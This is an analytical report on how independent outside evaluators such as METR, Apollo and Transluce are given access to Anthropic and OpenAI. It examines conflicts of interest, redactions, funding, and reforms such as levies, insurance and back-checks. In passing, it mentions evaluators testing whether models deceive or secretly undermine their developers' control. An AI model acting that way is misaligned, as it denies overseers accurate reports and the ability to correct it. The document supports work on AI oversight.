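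Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its new programme as keeping that pledge, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that it falls short of what Altman promised. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, quotes Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, who welcomes what the companies are doing but thinks their goodwill is not enough to rely on.

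### The terms of access

Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI systems. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment, offices and internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

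Amodei had proposed that Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes the law professor Lilian Edwards, who expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Two days before Anthropic's announcement, Stan's *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what assessors publish because they worried about trade secrets.

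OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models. Apollo described its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce described its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares three of the arrangements.

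| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team and length | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Who chose the assessor | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each team member |
| Payment from the company | None, but free use of its models | Apollo generally asks for the market rate | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
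| Who controls access | Anthropic | OpenAI, within an agreed scope | OpenAI, which decides on each request for more |
| What the company may redact | Certain sensitive information | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

In every case, the company chose its assessor. Three of OpenAI's four assessors also have a narrower job than a safety auditor would. Mowshowitz quotes the scope OpenAI published for each. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. METR sets its own priorities within that run. Apollo will test four claims, including that training did not encourage models to undermine their developers' control. Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

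Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use it to make their models safer. Like a security firm that a company hires to run a penetration test for its own use, Goodfire has good reason to find problems but less reason to make them public. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

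Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for embedded assessment, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

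Limits on conversations matter because an assessor often doesn't know which document to ask for. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving auditors a million documents is as useless as giving them none, and that they mainly need access to people. An employee worried about a model is also less likely to speak frankly if the company will hear about it first.

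Apollo cannot publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can publicly disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip but also gives it some control over evidence that might be hard to obtain otherwise.

Transluce faces a stricter limit, because it can publish results only about models that OpenAI has released, although it will also study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. In DeAngelo's terms, its chance of publicly reporting a problem with an internal model is zero, however good it is at finding one. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which Transluce can also approach directly if it disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions. The committee can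 act on the findings, but it is part of OpenAI's own governance.

OpenAI can also screen Transluce's staff for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are sensible reasons to reject someone, but a company that wanted a more lenient team could use them as a pretext. Transluce has promised to publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. If it also listed the staff OpenAI rejected, readers could judge whether the screening was fair.

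### Working for access instead of a fee

The three funding models for this work, nonprofit and commercial, differ more than the access terms do. METR is funded mainly by donations. It says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones. Its donors include foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

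Apollo takes nearly the opposite view. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay and says Apollo generally asks the company it works for to pay the market rate. Apollo refuses work if the payment depends on the result, turns down grants and investments from companies it evaluates, and removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from that company's evaluation. The ban on payment by results matches the accountants' code, but the client still pays, so the same self-interest threat remains.

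METR's refusal of fees removes the most obvious threat to its independence, but it still receives what it calls "significant free tokens" from AI companies. Tokens are the units of text by which companies measure and charge for the use of their models. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that tokens are the main product these companies sell, so METR is not independent if it accepts millions of dollars' worth of them. METR can't pay salaries with tokens, but it uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so losing them would hurt its work.

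Access probably matters more than tokens. METR lists five companies with which it has run trial risk assessments, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. By that count, METR is closer to the earlier example of an audit firm with 3 clients than to the one with 100. If access to each company is worth the same to METR, and a critical report has a 50% chance of ending its access to the company concerned, the expected loss from that report is half the value of access to one company.

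If METR softened a report and people found out, at worst its donors would leave and it would lose its work at all five companies. With a 5% chance of exposure, its expected loss would be a quarter of its access to one company, so softening the report would be the better choice. That would change only if the chance of exposure were above 10%.

Two of these assumptions may be too pessimistic. A company that has publicly promised to let assessors in would embarrass itself by removing one for criticising it. If the chance of losing access were 10% rather than 50%, honesty would serve the assessor's interest as long as the chance of exposure was above 2%. The calculation also treats access as valuable for its own sake, as a fee is to an accounting firm. METR's stated purpose is to publish evidence of danger, and access that depends on keeping quiet does little to serve it.

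But assessors who care about their mission can persuade themselves to be lenient too. They may soften a criticism this year so that they are still inside the company next year, when the models are more dangerous and a warning would matter more. This resembles the gradual build-up of concessions that Moore and colleagues describe in auditing, except that the motive is admirable. Transluce's pilot at OpenAI lasts six weeks, and Transluce already intends to return in early 2027 with broader and deeper access, though the details are not final.

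### The assessors' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a body whose members do this kind of work, has published a standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for an evaluation to count as independent. Transluce will use it to document its conditions at OpenAI. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, quotes its main provisions on independence:

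- The company under evaluation must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest, including a competitor's equity stake in the evaluator.
- The evaluator must state whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or its direct competitors.

Anthropic similarly defines independent evaluators as those who hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally.

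Bak-Coleman mainly objects that the question about employment covers only the present. An evaluator who left the company last month, finished a consulting job there, or is waiting for a job offer from it could truthfully answer no. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months. One of his examples is an economist who left OpenAI for METR and is credited in METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which evaluated OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention the economist's recent employment at OpenAI.

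The gap matters most for future jobs, since Cornaggia and colleagues found that credit rating analysts favoured their future employers. The evidence on people who have already moved is more mixed, and former employees bring knowledge that an assessor needs. A rule that treated past and future employment as equally serious would exclude many useful people for a smaller gain.

AEF-1 also bars only the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, so a rival could control it if the evaluator disclosed any equity stake the rival held. Anthropic, for example, invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. Bak-Coleman does not claim that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, or even that it still owns the stake. If Anthropic does still own it, the conflict would push Goodfire to be harsh on OpenAI, which is less worrying for the public than leniency. But OpenAI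 could reasonably object to the conflict, and could use it to dismiss an unwelcome finding. Medical guideline panels in the United States let a member with a comparable tie join the discussion but not vote.

Two more of his criticisms concern influence that no single evaluation would reveal. AEF-1 cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back, and it lets donors to evaluators hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The problem with donors would be easy to fix, but the hope of future access is hard to address with a disclosure rule, because every evaluator has it and saying so would tell readers nothing.

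Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 runs to about 19 pages and ignores the large literature on conflicts of interest. That literature gives another reason for caution, because AEF-1 relies heavily on disclosure, which backfired in experiments by Cain and colleagues. A reader who learns that an evaluator has friends at Anthropic can't work out how far to adjust the evaluator's judgment of how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating.

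OpenAI's protocols go beyond AEF-1's question about current jobs in one respect, because they include cooling-off periods as well as disclosure of conflicts.

### Friends, spouses and former colleagues

METR has disclosed that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". It has also worked out of Constellation, a research centre that hosts some of these companies' staff. Gyges considers the disclosure an understatement and argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it had to meet accountants' standards. Under those standards, an auditor would generally have a conflict if they or their boss had lived with or dated someone at the client.

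Curi also reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety expert who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and that an Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. This answers the objection about the appointment itself, but under a strict rule, it would also matter when discussions about it began.

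AI companies and safety officials defend such ties by pointing out that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at a leading developer are well suited to evaluate its models. Bird and colleagues' findings on former auditors partly support this, but mainly for junior staff. Ties between an assessor's managers and a company's leaders are more like the school ties that were associated with lenient audits in China.

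Gyges also traces some of METR's funding to Coefficient Giving, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI that gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, funded the organisation from which METR split off. Gyges concedes that METR has mostly ended its ties to the funder, but METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND that Coefficient Giving paid for.

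This is a large sum for METR, which estimated in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its main areas of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. Gyges suspects that the donors intended the RAND money to reach METR, but admits that this is impossible to prove. Even if they did, their motives would be unclear. Investors in Anthropic would profit from a flattering report, but people who fund research on the dangers of AI presumably want to hear about them. METR's two published rules do not necessarily exclude such donors, because a person can own part of an AI company without being an employee, and that person's donation is not funding from the company.

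METR's small size is a separate problem. METR told journalists it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert to match every role in the development team, because nobody else can check that role's work. A few people can still answer a narrow question well, but they are likely to rely on the company to tell them where to look, as the New York Fed's examiners relied on the banks they supervised.

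Those examiners had powers that METR lacks. Gyges calls Amodei's comparison with banking deceptive, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, while Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. That objection is sound. Gyges also accuses METR of complicity for not correcting the comparison. But METR had already said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

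Daily contact may also create new ties. Chiodo imagines auditors who get a badge and a desk, drink with the staff on Friday nights, and then find it hard to criticise people who are almost friends. Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Nobody has yet measured whether this happens to AI assessors, and METR's embedded team has not been at Anthropic long enough for anyone to tell.

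### What METR published about Anthropic

METR has assessed Anthropic several times, and its reports are better evidence of its independence than its list of donors. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR thought the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey that provided little evidence, and had counted a missing answer as a "no" when it summarised the results.

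METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of other evidence that included its own tests. It published two versions of its review, one of the report Anthropic first sent it and one that took account of planned corrections, and advised people to read the first. A critic could see the result as friendly with a few complaints attached, but the first version lets outsiders see what METR objected to before Anthropic fixed it, which financial audits rarely allow.

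A later disagreement was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that the effect was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR found in the private version of the report. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

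The public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader could easily have imagined a much smaller number. METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative. An assessor that wanted to please Anthropic could have let the sentence pass without writing anything false. Nobody outside the company could have noticed the problem without seeing the private report.

METR's largest study of Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on 5 November. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, or roughly 27 person-weeks. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing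 and the use of AI.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the true figure could plausibly be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. One estimate, based on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests, was 1.9 times, but it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR did the analysis. METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

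The finding alarmed people who fear that AI companies will soon use AI to build more powerful models with little human control, but Anthropic may not have minded it. Amodei had already warned about this acceleration and called on the industry to slow down. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and some investors may have welcomed faster progress. Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, wrote in a letter to a British parliamentary committee, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. The quarrel over "a factor of 2" is therefore a better test than this finding of whether METR is willing to contradict Anthropic.

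The redactions are the biggest weakness of the November assessment. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it did this to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had removed information, and say whether its findings depended on the removed information. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

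METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered several developers, had a similar restriction. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

Financial auditors do not publish their evidence either, but in the United States PCAOB inspectors can read it. When the chair of the British committee asked about the redactions, White refused to hand over the full report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

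A second reader would be especially useful here, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues argue that ambiguous evidence leaves the most room for bias in honest assessors. METR could have disclosed every redaction correctly and still have interpreted the evidence as its hosts and friends did.

One of the evaluators was also in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed this in its report, which counts in its favour because the AEF-1 checklist did not ask for it. The checklist asked only whether anyone on the team worked for the company at the same time, and METR correctly answered "No". Bak-Coleman uses the case to show how little that question covers. It is unclear whether the talks affected the estimate. The evaluator might have leaned toward whatever Anthropic believed, but Anthropic may not have had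 a strong preference about the answer, and other people worked on the estimate. Readers have to judge this without most of the important evidence. Taking the evaluator off the assessment would have removed the doubt.

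## Which safeguards fit AI assurance?

Financial auditors work under limits on job moves, consulting and dependence on a single client. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose similar rules for AI assessors: public registers of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between assessors and AI companies, restrictions on selling consulting to a company under assessment, and a ban on lead assessors owning shares in that company. Miles Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI, founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing. Some of his co-authors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would have to follow the rules.

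Brundage and colleagues say that these measures help reduce bias from familiarity and self-interest. As evidence, they cite a PCAOB page that lists the independence rules for American auditors but does not show that the rules work. Other research supports some of the measures much better than the rest.

### Testing the proposals

A public register would list each assessor's past employers, investments and advisory ties. The experiments on disclosure suggest that most readers could do little with this information, but a regulator could use it to keep a conflicted person off a team. Researchers could also use the register to test whether ties affect AI assessments, as they used signed audit reports to study school ties in China.

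There is good reason to require a cooling-off period before assessors join a company they have assessed, since credit rating analysts inflated the ratings of companies that later hired them. There is much less evidence about people who leave a company and then assess it, and excluding them would shrink an already small pool of assessors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on assessing the safety of the most advanced AI. They suggest that recent employees could do a narrow technical job on an assessment without leading it, though they admit that a lead assessor could be in charge in name only while a subcontractor does all the real work.

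A simpler rule would take people off an assessment as soon as they begin job talks with the company being assessed. It would take little effort to apply, and would have covered the METR evaluator who was negotiating with Anthropic about a job.

Limits on consulting have the weakest support, because most studies of auditors found no effect on average. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), who looked for lessons for AI in other kinds of audit in *Outsider Oversight*, took a harsher view of consulting. They cite the study by Causholli, Chambers and Payne, but do not mention that the effect it found disappeared after Sarbanes-Oxley. They also cite a 2009 study by Murphy and Sandino, in which pay consultants recommended higher salaries for chief executives when they offered those executives other services.

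A limit still makes sense for AI assessors. Fees seem to have done the most harm where auditors had little to fear from courts and regulators, and AI assessors are in that position now. A limit would also be easier to introduce before assessors build up consulting businesses.

Share ownership is a bigger problem in AI than in accounting because many AI experts hold equity in the leading companies. Brundage and colleagues would let people other than the lead assessor keep their shares if they disclose them, since a complete ban might leave too few qualified people. If a critical report cut a company's value by 5%, an assessor with $1 million of its shares would lose $50,000, while one with $100,000 in an index fund that has 2% of its money in the company would lose $100. Disclosure is therefore a poor safeguard against the bias from a $1 million stake, though index funds are a minor concern.

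Former employees of a private company may be unable to sell their shares quickly. They could still run tests that other people can repeat, while colleagues who own no shares interpret the results.

### Why accounting rules fit badly

Several features of AI assessment make borrowed safeguards weaker or harder to apply.

| Feature | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| Few clients | Losing one company can cost an assessor much of its work |
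| Few experts | Strict bans and frequent rotation could leave nobody qualified |
| Widely held shares | Many potential assessors gain when the company does well |
| Access at the company's discretion | An assessor that charges nothing can still fear losing access |
| Fast-changing systems | An accurate finding can be out of date within weeks |
| No restatements | A bad assessment may never come to light |

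The lack of restatements most weakens the view that reputation keeps assessors honest. If an assessor wrongly calls a model safe and no disaster follows, the error can go unnoticed and leave the assessor's reputation intact. Outsiders may find what the assessor missed by testing a model after its release, but they cannot test models that a company uses only internally.

The usual limit on fees, 15% of income from any one client, is unworkable when there are so few clients. An assessor whose only income is equal fees from five clients earns 20% from each, so all five exceed the limit. It would need at least seven such clients to comply. With five clients each paying $1 million a year, it would have to earn about $1.7 million elsewhere, a quarter of its total income.

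Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit. That would make the rule possible to follow, but the incentive to shade reports would remain. In the earlier example of two audit firms, a critical report had a 50% chance of losing the client, and a scandal drove away a quarter of the other clients. On those assumptions, an assessor that earns 20% of its income from each client gains by shading a report unless the chance of exposure is at least 50%.

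A fee limit would also miss METR's dependence on access, which counting clients would describe better than counting money does.

### Who could appoint and pay assessors

Raji and colleagues think that, ideally, an organisation should neither choose nor pay its auditor. They compared audit systems in fields including finance, food and medicine, mainly in the United States. Wherever the audited party chose and paid its auditor, the auditor needed accreditation. Accreditation can keep out incompetent auditors, but Gujarat's auditors had certificates and still reported false readings.

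Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards other ways of paying assessors. They recommended no particular scheme because there was so little evidence about any of the options. Each of the main options either replaces one conflict of interest with another or leaves the old one partly in place.

| Scheme | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Main conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
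| Regulator's pool | The regulator, perhaps at random | AI companies or taxpayers, through the regulator | The government may want a particular answer |
| Industry levy | Whoever runs the fund | AI companies, at a fixed rate | The companies may control the fund |
| Licensed verifiers | Usually the AI company | The AI company | Verifiers compete for the company's business |
| Insurance | The insurer | The AI company, through its premiums | The insurer cares about its own losses, not all the harm |
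| Philanthropy | Usually the AI company | Donors | Donors have investments and opinions |

The best evidence is for a pool, because the Gujarat experiment tested something close to one. Raji and colleagues attribute the improvement to payment from a common fund, but the experiment combined this with other changes.

A lottery among AI assessors would often have few entrants. Apollo concentrates on deception, for example, and the nonprofit SecureBio on biological risks, so only one or two groups might be qualified to answer a particular question. Having a regulator appoint the assessor would still help, because the company could not replace a strict assessor with a lenient one.

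But a government may want its country's AI companies to succeed, or may itself depend on their models. An assessor that gets all its work from one regulator has an incentive to take such preferences into account. The recent upheaval at the PCAOB shows that a regulator's independence can also change quickly.

A levy would determine who pays for assessments but not who chooses the assessor. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a basic assessment costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a deeper one lasting several months costs $1 million or more. Assessments with continuous access could cost several million dollars a year. A levy of 0.05% of revenue would raise $5 million from a company with $10 billion in revenue. The company would owe the same amount whatever the assessor found, so it could not use the payment to reward leniency.

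If an industry body ran the fund, however, the companies would jointly control the assessors' budget. No single company could buy a favourable report, but all of them might prefer a cheap and lenient system. Independent trustees and a rate set by law would make it harder for them to get one.

### Letting verifiers compete

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose a different division of labour. A government decides what outcomes it wants, then licenses private regulators to work out how companies should achieve them. AI companies have to buy this service, and the private regulators compete to provide it. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.)

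Legislators have proposed or adopted versions of this idea. According to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers. Connecticut has created a pilot in which the state can approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help AI companies in court but not fully protect them from liability. A California bill that would have protected companies from lawsuits failed this session.

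Supporters argue that specialists can keep up with AI better than a government agency can. Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for the idea, adds in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that the builder, the tester and the standard-setter would be separate organisations. At present, an AI company can fill all three roles.

AI Frontiers objects that the companies would typically still select and pay their verifiers. Verifiers could then win business by being lenient, as New York's vehicle-testing garages seem to have done. In Fathom's version, companies also choose whether to take part, so a weak certificate could attract those that most need to look safe.

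Hadfield and Clark argue that verifiers should compete on their services but not on how well they achieve public goals, because each would have to meet the government's standard to keep its licence. This could work for results a government can count, such as how many people get access to bank credit, but it works poorly for rare disasters. Suppose a strict verifier's clients have a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, and a lenient verifier's clients a 3% chance. After ten years, the lenient verifier would still have a 74% chance of a clean record, against 90% for the strict one. The government would have to judge both by their methods, which is the task it had hoped to delegate.

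A regulator could license several verifiers for their expertise without letting companies choose among them. It could assign the verifiers to companies and pay them from a levy. The verifiers could still develop competing methods, but they could not win work by being lenient.

### Making an insurer care

Ronen (2010), in *Corporate Audits and How to Fix Them*, argues that reforms to liability, reputation and competition still leave auditors working for management. He proposes instead that an insurer hire the auditor, the scheme Moore and colleagues favoured. Dontoh, Ronen and Sarath, in *Financial Statements Insurance*, conclude that this would direct capital to the most efficient companies. *The Economist*, excerpted in NYU Stern's *Prof. Joshua Ronen on accounting reform*, expected insurers to offer auditors generous bonuses for finding fraud, but noted that no insurer had voluntarily offered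 such cover.

AI Frontiers wants compulsory liability insurance for AI developers, so that insurers would have their own money at stake when they judge a company's safety. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives an encouraging precedent. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers only the nuclear industry, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts its premiums according to what it finds. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance but did not fund the article.)

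Trout also explains how insurance can encourage hiding evidence. An insurer that covers lawsuits wants to reduce what its customers have to pay, and hiding evidence can be cheaper than preventing harm. He cites research on cyber insurers that hired lawyers who buried damning information about breaches. An assessor working for such an insurer might report a problem to the insurer without the public learning of it.

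Limits on cover also weaken an insurer's incentive to pay for assessments. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 billion in harm, and the developer's policy pays at most $1 billion. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the insurer expects to lose only $1 million. A $3 million assessment that halved the risk would prevent $50 million in expected harm but save the insurer only $500,000, so the insurer would not pay for it.

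Insurers also compete for customers. Trout describes new insurance markets in which insurers charge too little so they can grow and collect data. The Institute for Law & AI attributes a boom in AI insurance start-ups partly to business customers who are wary of young AI vendors. A vendor that wants cover mainly to reassure these customers may prefer an insurer that asks few questions. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* points out that insurers gain from wider use of AI because it creates a market for them. They therefore have a reason to manage risks carefully, but also to avoid recommending that a company stop.

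To deal with these problems, Trout would require the leading developers to insure against catastrophes. He would ban captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure, and encourage a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its customers. The members of a mutual share its losses, so they have a reason to police each other. But a mutual would bring back part of the original conflict of interest, because the developers would own the organisation that hired their assessors. Those assessors would at least need a duty to report to someone outside the mutual.

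Insurance against AI risks is also in short supply for now. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes insurers excluding AI risks from their policies. It proposes that the government create a database of incidents to supply missing loss data and prepare to cover catastrophic losses beyond what private insurers can absorb. Government coverage might make insurance available, but the more of a catastrophic loss the government covers, the less reason an insurer has to pay for a thorough assessment.

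### What donors can and cannot buy

Donations can pay for work that no AI company wants and no government yet requires. The nonprofit Partnership on AI has asked funders to support independent assurance, especially at nonprofit and public-interest organisations. Donors can also fund an assessor for several years, so it does not need to please a particular company.

Some of AVERI's funders have a stake in some safeguards proposed for AI audits, though these may well be good ideas. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), the funders include Fathom, Coefficient Giving and the AI Underwriting Company. Fathom promotes licensed verifiers, and the AI Underwriting Company would benefit if governments required AI insurance. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention,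 and recommends that governments buying AI require the developers to have explicit insurance for AI risks.

AVERI has also taken donations from current and former employees of AI companies, though not from current executives. Brundage told Fortune that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. Some may also own shares in those companies, which would give them an interest in favorable audits. Donors who fear AI create the opposite risk, since an assessor that depends on them may hesitate to report that a model is safe. Capping how much of an assessor's income can come from any one donor would help with both problems.

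Money from donors does not give an assessor the right to enter a company, however.

### A right to stay

Under a system of guaranteed access, the company could remove an assessor only for specific reasons, such as a security breach, and an outside arbitrator would settle disputes. This might do more for METR's independence than any new source of money. For example, the assessor with five equal clients needed a 50% chance of exposure to make honesty the more profitable choice. If its chance of losing a client over a critical report fell from 50% to 5%, the necessary chance of exposure would also fall to 5%.

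The right would have to cover what the assessor sees as well as how long it stays. Raji and colleagues describe an audit commissioned by HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants. The auditor reviewed the documentation for only one of HireVue's assessments and did not independently test its data or models. People had to sign a confidentiality agreement to read the report. Raji and colleagues also cite a study of PricewaterhouseCoopers audits that missed serious violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand.

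Such limits are common in AI. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 publications about auditing whole AI systems and found that access to information strongly influenced how auditors designed their audits. Nearly two-thirds of the publications proposed a way of auditing instead of applying an existing one.

Brundage and colleagues suggest a useful rule taken from accounting standards. If a company withholds something without a good reason, the assessor should assume the worst about what is missing. A company could then no longer improve its report by hiding evidence.

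The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a step towards compulsory assessment. Companies that sign it must undergo independent outside evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. But this requirement does not stop a company from replacing one evaluator with another.

### Familiarity without starting over

Guaranteed access could worsen familiarity bias, because the same assessors might stay for years. Frequent rotation would reduce this problem but create others. In accounting, new audit firms ended old misstatements sooner but often did weaker work in their first year. A new AI assessor also depends on the company's staff for directions until it learns where the company keeps its records and who makes its decisions.

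Some of what an assessor learns about AI quickly goes out of date, so long service is less valuable than in accounting. A compromise would be to replace a team gradually. If a team of six changed two members every year, nobody would stay longer than three years, and at least four members would always have a year or more of experience.

This would limit friendships between individuals, but the assessor's organisation might still want to keep working with the company. Changing organisations would address that, but there are few to choose from. Brundage and colleagues also note that a company may worry about its secrets reaching a rival through a shared assessor.

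Back-checks avoid much of this problem because a second organisation repeats part of the work without taking over all of it. Suppose an assessor runs 50 tests and reports four of them too favourably. If another team repeats ten of the tests at random, it has a 60% chance of including at least one of those four. That is higher than the 50% chance of exposure needed for the assessor with five clients, but the second team must also notice the discrepancy and report it.

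The second team would need the same version of the model, so the company would have to keep a copy. Brundage and colleagues want assessors to document their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and want findings to expire when a system changes materially. Judgments are harder to check than tests because two honest teams might disagree about whether a risk is "very low". The second team should therefore read the evidence and write down its own view before seeing the first team's conclusion.

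Unannounced checks are another useful safeguard. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals, which patients found cleaner during periods when inspections took place. An AI company could similarly improve its practices just before a scheduled audit. Auditors who picked random logs without warning would get a better picture of how the company usually operates.

### AI auditors that share a model

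Assessors can also use AI to check AI. An AI auditor can read every record where a human team would read a sample, but it may have the same blind spots as the system it is checking. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) therefore recommends that auditors disclose which models, tools and safeguards the two systems share.

Suppose that a system and its AI auditor each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of faults. If they tend to miss the same ones, the share is higher:

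P(both miss) = a × b + r × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

Here a and b are the two systems' miss rates, and r is the correlation between their misses. r is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when both systems miss exactly the same faults. If each system misses 10% of faults and r is 0.5, the share of faults missed by both is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%.

| Out of 1,000 faults | Independent auditor | Auditor with correlation 0.5 |
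| --- | --- | --- |
| The system misses | 100 | 100 |
| The auditor catches, of those 100 | 90 | 45 |
| Both miss | 10 | 55 |

Each auditor misses 10% of all faults, so they would look equally good if tested separately. The difference appears only on the faults the system has already missed, which are the ones an audit is meant to find.

Auditing with more copies of the same AI model may add very little. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a simple model in which every copy misses certain faults, and each copy misses the others at random. At a correlation of 0.5, about 5.3% of faults would get past every copy, so even a hundred copies would do little better than one auditor, which misses 5.5%. This is a worst case, because other patterns of misses can produce the same correlation but leave more faults for extra copies to find.

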